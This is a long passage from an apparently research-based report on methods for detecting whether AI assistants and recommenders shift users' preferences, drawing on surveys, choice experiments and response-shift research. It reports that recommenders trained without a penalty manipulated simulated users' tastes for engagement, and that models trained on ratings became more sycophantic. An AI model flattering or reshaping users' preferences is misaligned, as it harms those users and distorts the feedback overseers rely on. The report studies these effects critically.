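People may also choose differently from how they say they would when nothing depends on their answer. Economists call this gap *hypothetical bias* and usually measure it by comparing what people say they would pay with what they do pay. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found an average bias of 21%. The review *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covered 159 comparisons and found that the stated amount was 3.2 times the real one on average. The difference between these averages suggests that the bias depends heavily on the goods and the method.

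Most counterfactual questions ask for a choice rather than a price, so *choice experiments*, in which people pick between described options, are a closer comparison. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. The bias was often negligible in studies of health choices and usually significant in studies of shopping and transport, while environmental studies gave mixed results. In the second part of the review, they note that only seven studies used people's natural behavior as the benchmark. Most used laboratory choices with some real consequences, so the evidence on everyday behavior is thinner than the number of studies suggests.

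Many studies found bias in how often people opted in and in how much they would pay in total, but not in how they traded one feature against another. For the meal service, this suggests that "Would you order the spicy dish or the mild one?" is less likely to get a biased answer than "Would you order the spicy dish?"

The bias also seems to depend on how the answer makes people look. In one pair of experiments, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias when choosing a voucher for themselves. The researchers argued that people overstated their giving because they enjoy presenting a good image of themselves. A reader asked what news she would read if nobody recorded her choices may therefore name more foreign affairs and less celebrity gossip than she would actually read.

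A company can cancel some of the bias in hypothetical answers by asking about both conditions hypothetically. Suppose customers' log-odds of accepting a spicy dish are 1.0 when the assistant records the answer and 0.6 when it doesn't, and that hypothetical questions add 0.3 to both. Customers then say they would accept 79% of dishes with recording and 71% without it. If the company compares the stated 71% with the actual 73%, it will find almost no steering. If it compares the two stated figures, it recovers the full 0.4 difference in log-odds. This works only if the bias is the same in both conditions.

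### Giving the answers consequences

A stronger remedy is to carry out one of the answers. Environmental economists often collect many choices from each participant, draw one at random and make it binding. The meal service could do the same.

1. It shows a customer ten dishes. For each, it asks whether she would accept if the assistant learned from her answer, and whether she would accept if it didn't.
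2. A computer draws one of her 20 answers at random.
3. The company acts on the answer it drew. If she accepted, the dish arrives. If the question was one with recording, the assistant learns from that answer. The assistant never receives the other 19.

With K answers, each equally likely to be drawn, her expected payoff is

(1/K) × [v₁(a₁) + v₂(a₂) + … + v_K(a_K)],

where v_k(a_k) is how good the result is for her if the computer draws question k and she gave the answer a_k. Each answer appears in only one term. She therefore does best by answering every question as if it were the only one.

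The two-week trial could estimate steering only for a group, but this method compares two answers from the same person. Suppose one customer accepts eight of the ten dishes with recording and five without it, while another accepts eight either way. Their ordinary logs look the same, but only the first customer's answers depend on what the assistant learns. The three-dish difference could still be partly chance, though asking about the same dish twice in one sitting should reduce the effect of passing cravings.

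Seeing both versions side by side may also affect customers' answers. Demand effects may lead some customers to exaggerate the difference, while others will try to be consistent and give the same answer twice. Haghani and colleagues report that one study found less hypothetical bias when the same people made both hypothetical and real choices, and attributed this to consistency. However, Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias in such designs. The company can check for both problems by showing some randomly chosen customers only one version.

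Real consequences may not always matter. Some early environmental studies found no significant difference between hypothetical and binding choices, while later ones did. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2020) compared the two for choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Students in Spain and 721 people in rural Nigeria chose mostly the same way whether or not the money was real. The researchers warn that this doesn't carry over to choices about risk or about other people. They also found that paying only one participant in ten was a poor substitute for paying everyone. The meal service should therefore carry out one answer for each customer, rather than every answer from a few customers chosen at random.

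This method can test only conditions that the company can create. The company can leave an answer unrecorded or send a dish from a fixed menu, but it can't return a customer to the time before she used the assistant, so her answer about what she would choose in that condition will always be hypothetical. Where a binding draw is impractical, simpler remedies include a script that warns people about the bias, an oath to answer truthfully, and a follow-up question about how certain they are. Haghani and colleagues conclude that such remedies reduce the bias overall, with some variation.

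### When the learner reads the answer

The argument for honest answers fails if the assistant reads all 20 of them. Her payoff then also includes the value of the assistant's later suggestions, which depends on every answer. The Spotify user who skips his guilty pleasure to avoid recommendations of similar songs has the same reason to tell Spotify that he wouldn't have played it anyway.

Using people's answers to correct the system's estimates gives them another reason to misreport. Suppose a customer steers the assistant by acting as if spicy food were worth 1.0 to her, when it is worth only 0.6. If the assistant asks how much of her behavior is steering and subtracts that amount, an honest answer lowers its estimate to 0.6 and undoes her effort. She does better by saying that she never steers.

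According to field experiments described by Haghani and colleagues, people answer truthfully about public goods if they believe their answers have a real chance of influencing policy. A vote on whether to plant trees affects that decision, but an answer to a value learner also affects many later decisions, so believing that it counts can make people answer less honestly.

The company should therefore have someone other than the assistant ask the questions, keep the answers out of customers' profiles, and tell customers this when asking. It can still use the answers to decide how much weight the assistant gives to everyone's behavior. A customer then has little to gain from answering strategically, because her answer is one of thousands. These protections are missing when a chat assistant asks its own user, "Would you have told me this if I had no memory?"

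### Asking a model instead

Carroll and colleagues developed a five-step method that uses only logs to estimate how users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed. The method compares this with how their preferences would change under a reference recommender.

1. *Assume how preferences lead to choices.* A list of numbers u represents a user's preferences and another list x represents an item. The item's value to her is the product u·x, which is larger the better they match. She picks x with a probability proportional to s(x) × e^(β u·x), where s(x) is the item's share of what the feed shows and β is higher when her choices are less random. This is a version of the logit model.
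2. *Learn how preferences move.* Nobody can observe preferences, so the analyst trains a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from what she has seen and chosen so far. The choice rule turns the estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training improves the predictions.
3. *Simulate the candidate.* The computer draws a feed from the candidate recommender, draws a choice from the model, adds both to the user's history and repeats. The average over many runs shows where her preferences would go.
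4. *Simulate the reference.* Another network uses later behavior to estimate the user's preferences at the start. The computer then simulates her from that point under a recommender that shows items at random. Carroll and colleagues call the result *natural preference shifts* and treat it as an approximation of having no recommender.
5. *Penalize the difference.* The analyst adds up how much more the chosen items are worth to the user under her new preferences than under the reference ones, and trains the recommender to keep this gap small.

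The size of the penalty is easiest to see in the test environment, where a taste is a direction on a circle and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the taste and the item. Suppose a user's taste starts at 130°, and the recommender moves it to 270° and then shows her items at 270°. Each item is now worth 1 to her, but by her original taste it is worth cos 140°, or −0.77, so the gap is 1.77. A measure of engagement would record only the current value of 1.

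Carroll and colleagues compare each user's current preferences with her initial preferences and with her natural preferences, meaning those she would have developed without the system. Their training objective gives equal weight to the value of the chosen items under each of the three.

#### Results on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because testing it requires knowing the users' true preferences. The users started with tastes around 130° and tended to shift toward tastes the feed would satisfy. Their choices were least random around 270°, so a recommender could get the most engagement by moving them there. Under the random recommender, they mostly drifted the other way, toward 80°.

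The table shows results for recommenders that maximize long-run reward. Carroll and colleagues trained some of them directly on the simulated users and others on the model fitted to those users' logs, as a real company would have to do. In both cases, the scores are based on the users' true preferences and are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Value of the chosen items under | Trained on users, no penalty | Trained on users, penalty | Trained on fitted model, no penalty | Trained on fitted model, penalty |
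|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, the recommenders chose items that suited the tastes they had created but had negative value under the users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but value under current preferences fell by 30% in the first pair of columns and by 14% in the second. A recommender that optimized only for the next click, without a penalty, scored in between, with a sum of 9.69.

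The fitted model was better at ranking recommenders than at measuring their influence. It scored the unpenalized recommender trained on it at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, and the penalized one at 15.15 instead of 15.52. It estimated that the unpenalized recommender's items were worth 1.48 under natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.83. A designer would still have picked the right recommender, but an investigator would have seriously underestimated how far users had moved.

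The logs also made the task easier than it may be in practice. In half of the simulated histories, the recommender showed an even mixture of content 80% of the time, much like the random reference. A company that has only run an adaptive feed has no such data, so its model would have to extrapolate.

The simulated shift also depends on how users respond to what they see. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, mathematically analyzed an assumed rule under which users' preferences move toward what is recommended. A recommender designed for fixed tastes could still learn the population's preferences under certain conditions, but one that explored less could polarize them. Carroll and colleagues avoid assuming the rule by learning it from logs, but this works only if the first step is right about how preferences lead to choices.

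#### Does the method mistake strategy for preference?

The choice rule assumes a naive user, so the method will record a taste of 1.0 even if the dinner customer accepts 73% of spicy dishes purely to steer the assistant.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that poor predictions of users' choices can reveal a wrong choice rule. That check wouldn't help here because both explanations predict 73%, so they have the same average log loss, about 0.58. The method still performed well when Carroll and colleagues deliberately gave it a wrong choice rule, but they changed only how random the choices were. Their simulated users never chose an item to influence the feed, so the test provides little evidence about users who do.

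If the logs include the old rotation, the model can also learn that acceptance stays at 50% without the assistant. It would then answer the counterfactual question correctly but wrongly attribute her choices to a taste that the assistant had created. As with the shaped rewards, the mistake would show once the company told her that her answers no longer mattered, because the model has no input for what she has been told.

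The penalty would then discourage a change in taste that never happened. That might do little harm in her case, since her taste hasn't changed. It would do more harm to someone who was already steering when the log began, as many participants in the music study said they do on their own platforms. The estimate of that person's initial preferences would include the steering, and the penalty would discourage the recommender from moving away from that estimate.

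Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce the same choices, and argue that inferring preferences is too difficult without assuming some choice rule. An analyst could add a term for steering, but would then need data that distinguish steering from preferences.

#### Language models as stand-ins for users

An analyst can use a language model to simulate users without fitting a model of their preferences. The analyst gives the language model a customer's history and asks what the customer would have ordered without the assistant. Peng and colleagues found a weak match between digital twins and the people they imitated, which is a reason for caution.

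That test used questions with known answers, but nobody knows what a particular customer would have ordered without the assistant. A twin built from her recent orders would also copy any steering by the assistant. The meal service could instead build twins of holdout customers, using only data from before the launch, and test how well they predict what those customers later ordered from the rotation. If the twins can't predict the choices of people who never had the assistant, the company has no reason to trust their predictions for people who did.

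## Checking behavior against what people say they want

The company can ask customers what they like and what they expect now, instead of asking them to imagine life without the assistant. It can repeat the questions as they keep using the assistant, and compare changes in each customer's answers with changes in her log.

### Separate questions for values and beliefs

The meal service needs to ask the customer separately about her taste, her beliefs about health and her plans for steering the assistant, because her answer to "How much do you want spicy dinners?" may mix all three.

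| What the company wants to know | A question that asks for it |
|---|---|
| Values | Two dishes cost the same and are equally healthy, but only one is spicy. How much would you enjoy each, from 0 to 10? |
| Beliefs about the world | What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that a spicy dish on our menu is healthier than the mild version? |
| Beliefs about the system | If you decline tonight's spicy dish, what is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that your menu will become milder? |

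The question about values fixes the price and the health effects so that her beliefs about them can't affect her answer. Hypothetical bias can still affect it, since her answer doesn't determine what she eats for dinner.

The questions about beliefs ask for probabilities because "fairly likely" may mean 60% to one person and 85% to another. The economist Charles Manski recommended this approach in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), arguing that researchers should measure expectations instead of assuming them. The company can also compare the probabilities with what happens. If only 5% of refusals lead to a milder menu, a customer who answers 50% has a mistaken belief that the company can correct.

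The company can also use probabilities to estimate how much of a change in behavior the customer's beliefs explain. Suppose the dinner customer thought before launch that a spicy dish had a 20% chance of being the healthier one, and now thinks the chance is 70%. If knowing for certain that a dish is healthier adds 0.6 to her log-odds of accepting it, the new belief adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. She also thinks that refusing has a 50% chance of making her menu milder, which the old rotation never did. If avoiding a milder menu adds 0.8 to her log-odds, this belief adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Her acceptance rate rose from 50% to 73%, or by 1.0 in log-odds. The two beliefs explain 0.7 of that, which leaves 0.3 for a change in taste.

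The calculation depends on the accuracy of the 0.6 and 0.8 figures. The company can estimate the 0.6 by putting accurate health labels on some dishes and seeing how much acceptance rises. It has no equally direct way to measure the 0.8, so the estimate for steering is less certain. Some people also answer "50%" when they have no idea, and a follow-up question can separate them from those who think the chances are even.

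### When to ask

Before launch, the company should ask people what they want. It should repeat the questions, with the same wording, after one, three and six months, and ask the holdout group on the same days.

Answering the same questions repeatedly may change people. A customer who is asked every month whether she likes chili may start to pay attention to chili. The company can check for this by including in each survey some randomly chosen customers who haven't answered before. If their answers differ from those of the regular participants, the survey has probably had an effect.

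People seem to accept being asked what they want. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 530 people about ways of personalizing AI. On a 100-point acceptability scale, participants gave an average of 74.2 to methods that rely on their explicit ratings or stated preferences, and 52.5 to methods that infer what they want from sources such as chat history or demographic details.

### Reading the four combinations

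Each customer's behavior and stated values may have shifted or stayed the same, which gives four combinations.

| | Stated values stable | Stated values shifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Behavior stable** | No sign of changed values, though changes in beliefs may cancel out | A new taste that habit or strategy hides, or a change in how people answer |
| **Behavior shifted** | Changed beliefs, strategy or different options, or a change in taste that the answers miss | Changed values, if beliefs stayed the same |

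The customer's acceptance rate and taste could both stay the same if she came to think that spicy food is healthy, and so accepted more of it, but also declined some dishes to avoid too many curries. The belief questions would reveal both changes. The company would want to know about them because correcting only one would shift her behavior.

If only her behavior changed, the company can use her answers about her beliefs to decide what to check next. If she now expects that refusing will make her menu milder, steering is a likely explanation, and the company can test it with unrecorded sessions. If none of her beliefs changed, the company should check whether the dishes did, and whether she still uses the 0-to-10 scale the same way.

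*Only stated values shifted.* Suppose a user once rated spicy food 5 and now rates it 7, but still accepts half of the spicy dishes her assistant sends. She may be holding back so that the assistant doesn't send too many, or she may be ordering out of habit. Her new rating may also reflect the adventurous eater she would like to be. If her tastes did change, a value learner that uses only behavior would miss it.

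When a person's choices and her stated enjoyment both change, the direction of each change matters. If she accepts more spicy dishes, says she enjoys them more, and reports the same beliefs as before, a change in values is the leading explanation. If she accepts more of them but says she enjoys them less, something other than taste is driving her choices, such as a belief that chili is good for her.

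These readings are starting points for further tests, since answers vary for many reasons besides a change in values.

### How much answers change anyway

In a 2023 study called PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote two to five sentences describing how they wanted AI to behave. About two years later, Kirk and colleagues recruited 530 of them again, showed them their own descriptions and asked whether these still held. 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that they did. Their behavior had changed far more, with the share who used language models every day rising from 5.3% to 32.3%.

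By the table's categories, behavior shifted and stated values were stable. But the question made it easy for participants to agree with their earlier descriptions, because people like to be consistent and were looking at their own words. Kirk and colleagues let participants edit their descriptions, and 46.8% did. The researchers call these edits small, with an average of 121 characters inserted, deleted or replaced, but that is about the length of a sentence, which can be enough to reverse a preference. They also used a language model to extract and group the preferences in the descriptions. Only the desire for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants. A stricter test would ask a random half of the participants to write a new description before they saw the old one.

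Everyday preferences seem to move more. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as how much they like crowded places or planning ahead, on a seven-point scale. They also named a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six preferences again.

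The researchers counted an event as having changed someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that measure, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The figure depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and 69.6% at one point, and falling to 6.6% at four points.

It is unclear how many of these changes the events caused. Suppose 13% of ratings change by three points or more within two weeks for unrelated reasons, such as mood or careless answers. If the six ratings changed independently, two to five of them would change this much in about 18% of cases even if no event had any effect. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their main estimate, but the dataset records them. Comparing them with the events that took place would show how much ratings change when a planned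 experience doesn't happen. The sample was also unusual, because 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

A company can't use 17.5% as the normal rate of change among its own customers, but the figure shows why it needs to know their normal rate. Suppose 12% of the holdout and 20% of the customers with the assistant change their rating of spicy food by three points or more in three months. Only the eight-percentage-point difference is evidence that the assistant had an effect. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the company needs about 340 people in each group to detect it.

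Li and colleagues collected these ratings to build a test for AI models. In the test, simulated users mention life events that change their preferences, and a model has to pick the reply that suits them now. For 200 of the questions, the researchers gave two recent models only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon answered 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively, which is a reason to ask people directly.

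### When beliefs and preferences change together

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about beliefs and preferences separately in three experiments with 1,951 participants. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and imagined discussing it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. They rated both on seven-point scales for emotional support, lack of judgment, confidentiality and advice, and chose which they would rather talk to.

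In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text chat with an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had chosen. Afterwards, participants rated their partner again and chose a partner for next time. Among the 944 people analyzed, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

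Participants' beliefs also changed. They rated the AI's emotional support 1.07 points higher after the chat than before, and its lack of judgment 0.52 points higher. Those who talked to a person rated that person's lack of judgment 1.23 points higher than they had expected, but their emotional support about as they had expected.

The main analysis shows that beliefs and choices both changed, but it doesn't estimate how much of the change in choices is explained by the change in beliefs. The reported figures allow a rough estimate. Before the chats, people who saw a larger advantage for humans in emotional support or lack of judgment were more likely to choose a human. If this relationship, measured in standard deviations as in the study's other regressions, also holds when one person's ratings change, the new ratings predict the following shifts in choices.

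| Group and changed rating | Change in points | Predicted shift toward AI, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to an AI: AI's emotional support | +1.07 | +0.69 |
| Talked to an AI: AI's lack of judgment | +0.52 | +0.23 |
| Talked to a person: person's emotional support | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| Talked to a person: person's lack of judgment | +1.23 | −0.54 |

The predicted difference between the two groups is about 1.35 in log-odds, and the observed difference, between 70.1% and 45.5%, is 1.03. The change in beliefs is therefore large enough to account for the entire difference, and a value learner should not conclude from the new choices alone that people value human contact less.

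The calculation can't show that the beliefs caused people's wish to repeat the chat, because a pleasant chat may raise both that wish and every rating of the partner. The later ratings described one conversation, rather than AI or strangers in general. People's values may also have changed, for example if they came to care more about not being judged. Participants in the two chat experiments rated the importance of each quality beforehand, and asking again afterwards would have tested for such a change.

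The ratings also depended on what people had wanted. Those who chose an AI and got one rated the conversation better than those who chose a person and got an AI. Yet a language model's scores showed no difference in how empathetic the AI's replies to the two groups were. Satisfaction ratings used to measure values are therefore likely to also reflect whether people got what they wanted.

#### Four weeks of daily conversations

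Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, with a final sample of 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

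| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The nearest thing to a control is the group that discussed non-personal topics, whose preferences barely changed. This makes it unlikely that the season, the news or answering the survey twice caused the shift in the other groups. But everyone used ChatGPT every day, so the comparison measures the effect of conversation topics, not how people's preferences would have developed without a chatbot.

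The groups also started further apart, at 31.6% and 20.2%, than random assignment would usually leave them if each had about 330 people. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, fewer than 1,000 remained after dropout and exclusions, and the groups may have lost different kinds of people. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial choice, the effect of personal topics remained clear, with about three times the odds of choosing AI at the end.

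The researchers report people's choices in this study but no ratings of the four beliefs, so we can't tell whether people came to expect more from AI or to want something different. They also note that they measured what people said they would choose, so it remains open whether people turned to AI more often in their daily lives.

### When statements and behavior disagree from the start

A gap between what people say and what they do isn't evidence that anything has changed, because the gap may have existed all along. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured such a gap on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-based feed, which ranks tweets by how likely the user is to react to them, and the ten latest tweets in the chronological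 feed. The users then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The researchers also built a third feed from the answers, scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty available. The table gives the effects of the engagement-based feed in standard deviations, and the direction of the change when the researchers ranked by stated preference instead.

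| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological | Stated-preference feed compared with engagement-based |
|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | Lower |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 | Lower |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | Lower |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 | No significant difference |
| User wants to see tweets like these | +0.06 | Higher, by construction |

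In Twitter's internal experiments, users spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. But users said they wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. A value learner that relied on engagement would have wrongly concluded that users preferred the engagement-based feed's political tweets.

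Ranking by stated preference had a drawback. It made the feed less partisan mainly by showing fewer tweets from the other political side. The feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much as before toward the other side. Milli and colleagues caution that the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the tweets in their small pool. With more tweets to choose from, users might have said they wanted civil posts from the other side.

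The gap between what people do and what they say they want also depends on which behavior the system counts. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held with the values expressed in posts, using rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well (0.30), while the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them (−0.15).

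Likes and reposts correlated with stated values, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.41 for Democrats and Republicans. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts they object to. They also cite Twitter's published code, which gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin because they made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, or roughly 65 replies if that share applies to the 961 reactions the researchers analyzed.

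Even a person's own statements don't always agree. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants talked to four AI models at once, then ranked them and rated each on a 100-point scale. The highest-rated model was the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. These ratings and rankings agreed with behavior, such as which model a participant wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random.

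The company should therefore check whether the gap between statements and behavior has widened since launch. If a customer accepted 50% of spicy dishes and rated them 3 out of 10 before launch, a low rating today is little evidence that the assistant changed her behavior.

### When the scale changes its meaning

A customer who rates spicy food 5 out of 10 both before the assistant launches and six months later may still have come to like it much more. If the assistant introduced her to better curries than she had known, a 10 now stands for a better dish, so her old 5 would be a lower number on her new scale. Health researchers call this problem *response shift*.

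*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines response shift as any case where a change in the thing being measured doesn't fully explain the change in scores. The term dates from a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic.

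Vanier and colleagues describe three ways in which this can happen:

- *Recalibration* is a change in the person's internal standard. A patient rates back pain 5 out of 10, then suffers a kidney stone and rates the same back pain 3, because the worst pain she can imagine is now worse.
- *Reprioritization* is a change in how much the parts of something matter. After a car crash leaves someone with a permanent disability, relationships may come to count for more in her quality of life than physical abilities.
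- *Reconceptualization* is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. After a depression, someone may count exhaustion as part of mental health.

Health researchers want to separate all of these from changes in health. A value learner needs to separate reprioritization from recalibration, because reprioritization is a change in values, which the company wants to know about, and recalibration is the main source of error.

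#### The then-test

Howard and colleagues proposed a remedy, the *then-test*. After people give their current rating, they rate their earlier state again, on the scale as they understand it now. Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, give the formulas:

- Unadjusted change = current rating − original earlier rating.
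- Adjusted change = current rating − earlier state as re-rated now.
- Recalibration = adjusted change − unadjusted change.

Suppose the meal service asks customers with the assistant and customers in the holdout how much they enjoy spicy food, from 0 to 10. The figures are averages.

| | With the assistant | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before launch | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rating after six months | 5.0 | 5.0 |
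| Taste before launch, as re-rated after six months | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Unadjusted change | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted change | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Recalibration | 1.5 | 0.4 |

Without the then-test, the company would see stable ratings and a higher acceptance rate, which it would probably attribute to steering or a changed belief. The then-test suggests that customers with the assistant like spicy food 1.5 points more than they used to. Customers in the holdout, who don't have the assistant, show an apparent gain of 0.4 points, perhaps because people misremember. Subtracting that gain leaves 1.1 points for the assistant's effect.

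The correction can be large in real data. Marmura and colleagues followed 171 patients who had surgery to reconstruct a knee ligament. One and two years later, patients rated their current condition and re-rated their condition before the operation, on scales from 0 to 100. They generally remembered their knees as worse than they had reported at the time, and the average recalibration ranged from 3 to 18 points. Three-quarters of patients shifted by at least 10 points on at least one scale.

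However, the then-test can't distinguish recalibration from bad memory. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory in which people infer their past state from how they feel now and how much they think they should have changed, rather than remembering it. A patient who expects surgery to help would then remember the knee as worse than it was, and a customer who has heard that the assistant "broadens your tastes" would remember their old tastes as blander than they were. The holdout wouldn't correct for this, because its members have no such expectation. The then-test can also miss part of a real change if customers make the opposite error and assume they always liked what they like now.

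The objection to the retrospective pretest, or then-test, is that it replaces the biases of a conventional pretest with other biases (*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, a study of how patients arrive at their then-test answers). A company that uses the method should report the adjusted and unadjusted changes together and check further if they differ greatly.

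The procedure can at least avoid some errors. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a nurse told brain-tumor patients to judge their earlier state afresh rather than try to remember and copy their old answers. *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, a breast cancer study, randomized whether patients rated their current or their earlier state first, and cites previous work in which the order made little difference.

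#### Checking whether the questions still work the same way

Another approach doesn't rely on memory. The company asks several questions about the same taste and checks whether the answers still fit together as they did before. Researchers call this a test of *measurement invariance* over time. A common model for the answer to question i at time t is

answer = τ_i + λ_i × taste_t + noise,

where τ_i is the question's starting level and λ_i is how strongly the answer responds to taste. If the questions have kept their meaning, τ_i and λ_i are the same at both times.

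Suppose the company uses three questions with λ values of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2. If taste rises by 1, the answers should rise by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2. If the first two rise as expected but the answer to the third, "I enjoy very hot food", doesn't move, customers may now reserve "very hot" for hotter dishes. The company can estimate a new τ for that question and use the other two to estimate the change in taste. The test fails if customers recalibrate on every question by a matching amount, because the answers still change in the expected proportions. It also needs enough questions that most have probably kept their meaning.

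The company can look for reprioritization in a similar way. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes checking whether each part's effect on an overall rating changes over time. The company could ask customers to rate each dinner overall and on heat, price and convenience. If an extra point for heat used to add 0.2 to the overall rating and now adds 0.5, heat matters more to customers than it did. The company would still have to rule out a change in how they use the heat scale.

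Asking people to choose is another safeguard, because a question like "Which of these two dishes would you rather eat?" has no rating scale that people might start to use differently. A company that includes a few such questions in every survey can see whether the answers change when the ratings do.

### Answers that are strategic or that the system has shaped

Survey answers can be strategic even when someone other than the assistant asks the questions. Shi and colleagues raise a version of this problem in their own experiments, where participants who hadn't got the partner they asked for may have named the opposite partner the next time, hoping to get the one they wanted.

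The company can measure this behavior by telling a random half of the surveyed customers that the assistant will learn from their answers and the other half that it won't, and keeping both promises. If the first half rates spicy food 7 on average and the second half rates it 6, about one point of the higher rating comes from customers trying to influence the assistant, unless customers answer more carefully when they know the assistant will learn from them.

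A harder problem is that the system may change what people say they want as well as what they do. In the chat experiments, five minutes with an AI shifted people's stated preference. In the 28-day study, participants whose AI validated their feelings one standard deviation more often had about twice the odds of preferring AI at the end, after adjustment for their initial preference. This correlation may not be causal, since people who talk about their problems more are likely to get more validation, but it fits the possibility that a system's manner affects what people say they want.

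Training on people's ratings can strengthen this effect. Kirk and colleagues trained models on preferences that participants expressed in 2023, and the trained models scored 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale for *sycophancy*, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Each extra point of sycophancy added about 2.3 points to a conversation's rating out of 100, holding reply length and three other traits constant. If a company uses such ratings to check a system it trained to score well on them, the results will tend to favor the system.

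Agreement between what people say they want and what they do doesn't show that a change happened independently of the system, because the system may have changed both. Giving the same survey to a holdout group that doesn't use the assistant can show whether the assistant had this effect on average, but not whether the company should act on the new values. Only the answers collected before launch are certain to be free of the assistant's influence, though other feeds and assistants may already have influenced them.

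## Modeling beliefs and strategy when estimating values

The dinner trial and the surveys each measure one part of a shift in behavior. A *structural model* puts the parts into one equation, with separate terms for values, beliefs and strategy, and estimates them together. The company can then combine several kinds of evidence and predict what customers would do under an untried system, but the analyst has to make assumptions about how people choose.

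### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship fitted to data from one policy can fail under another, because people take the policy into account when they decide what to do. The standard example is that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high in the decades after the Second World War. A government that raises inflation on purpose to create jobs may find the pattern disappears, because workers and firms come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices.

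The same problem arises whenever the company changes a value learner. Suppose the meal service plans to make its assistant forget each answer after five evenings. An analyst who treats the current 73% acceptance rate as a measure of customers' tastes would predict the same rate for the new version, but customers who accept meals to steer the assistant will have less reason to do so.

Economists call a model *reduced-form* if it summarizes behavior without inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust point out that such a model can still predict the effect of a policy if the policy has varied enough in the past. If the company had already tried memories of two, ten and forty evenings, it could fit a curve to the results and estimate the effect of five. For a change without a close precedent, it needs a structural model.

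Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied little, so the data contain almost no evidence of what a lower rate would do. Researchers therefore estimated people's preferences for owning and trading cars under the existing tax and used them to simulate other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gas could make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. These predictions depend on the model describing preferences correctly.

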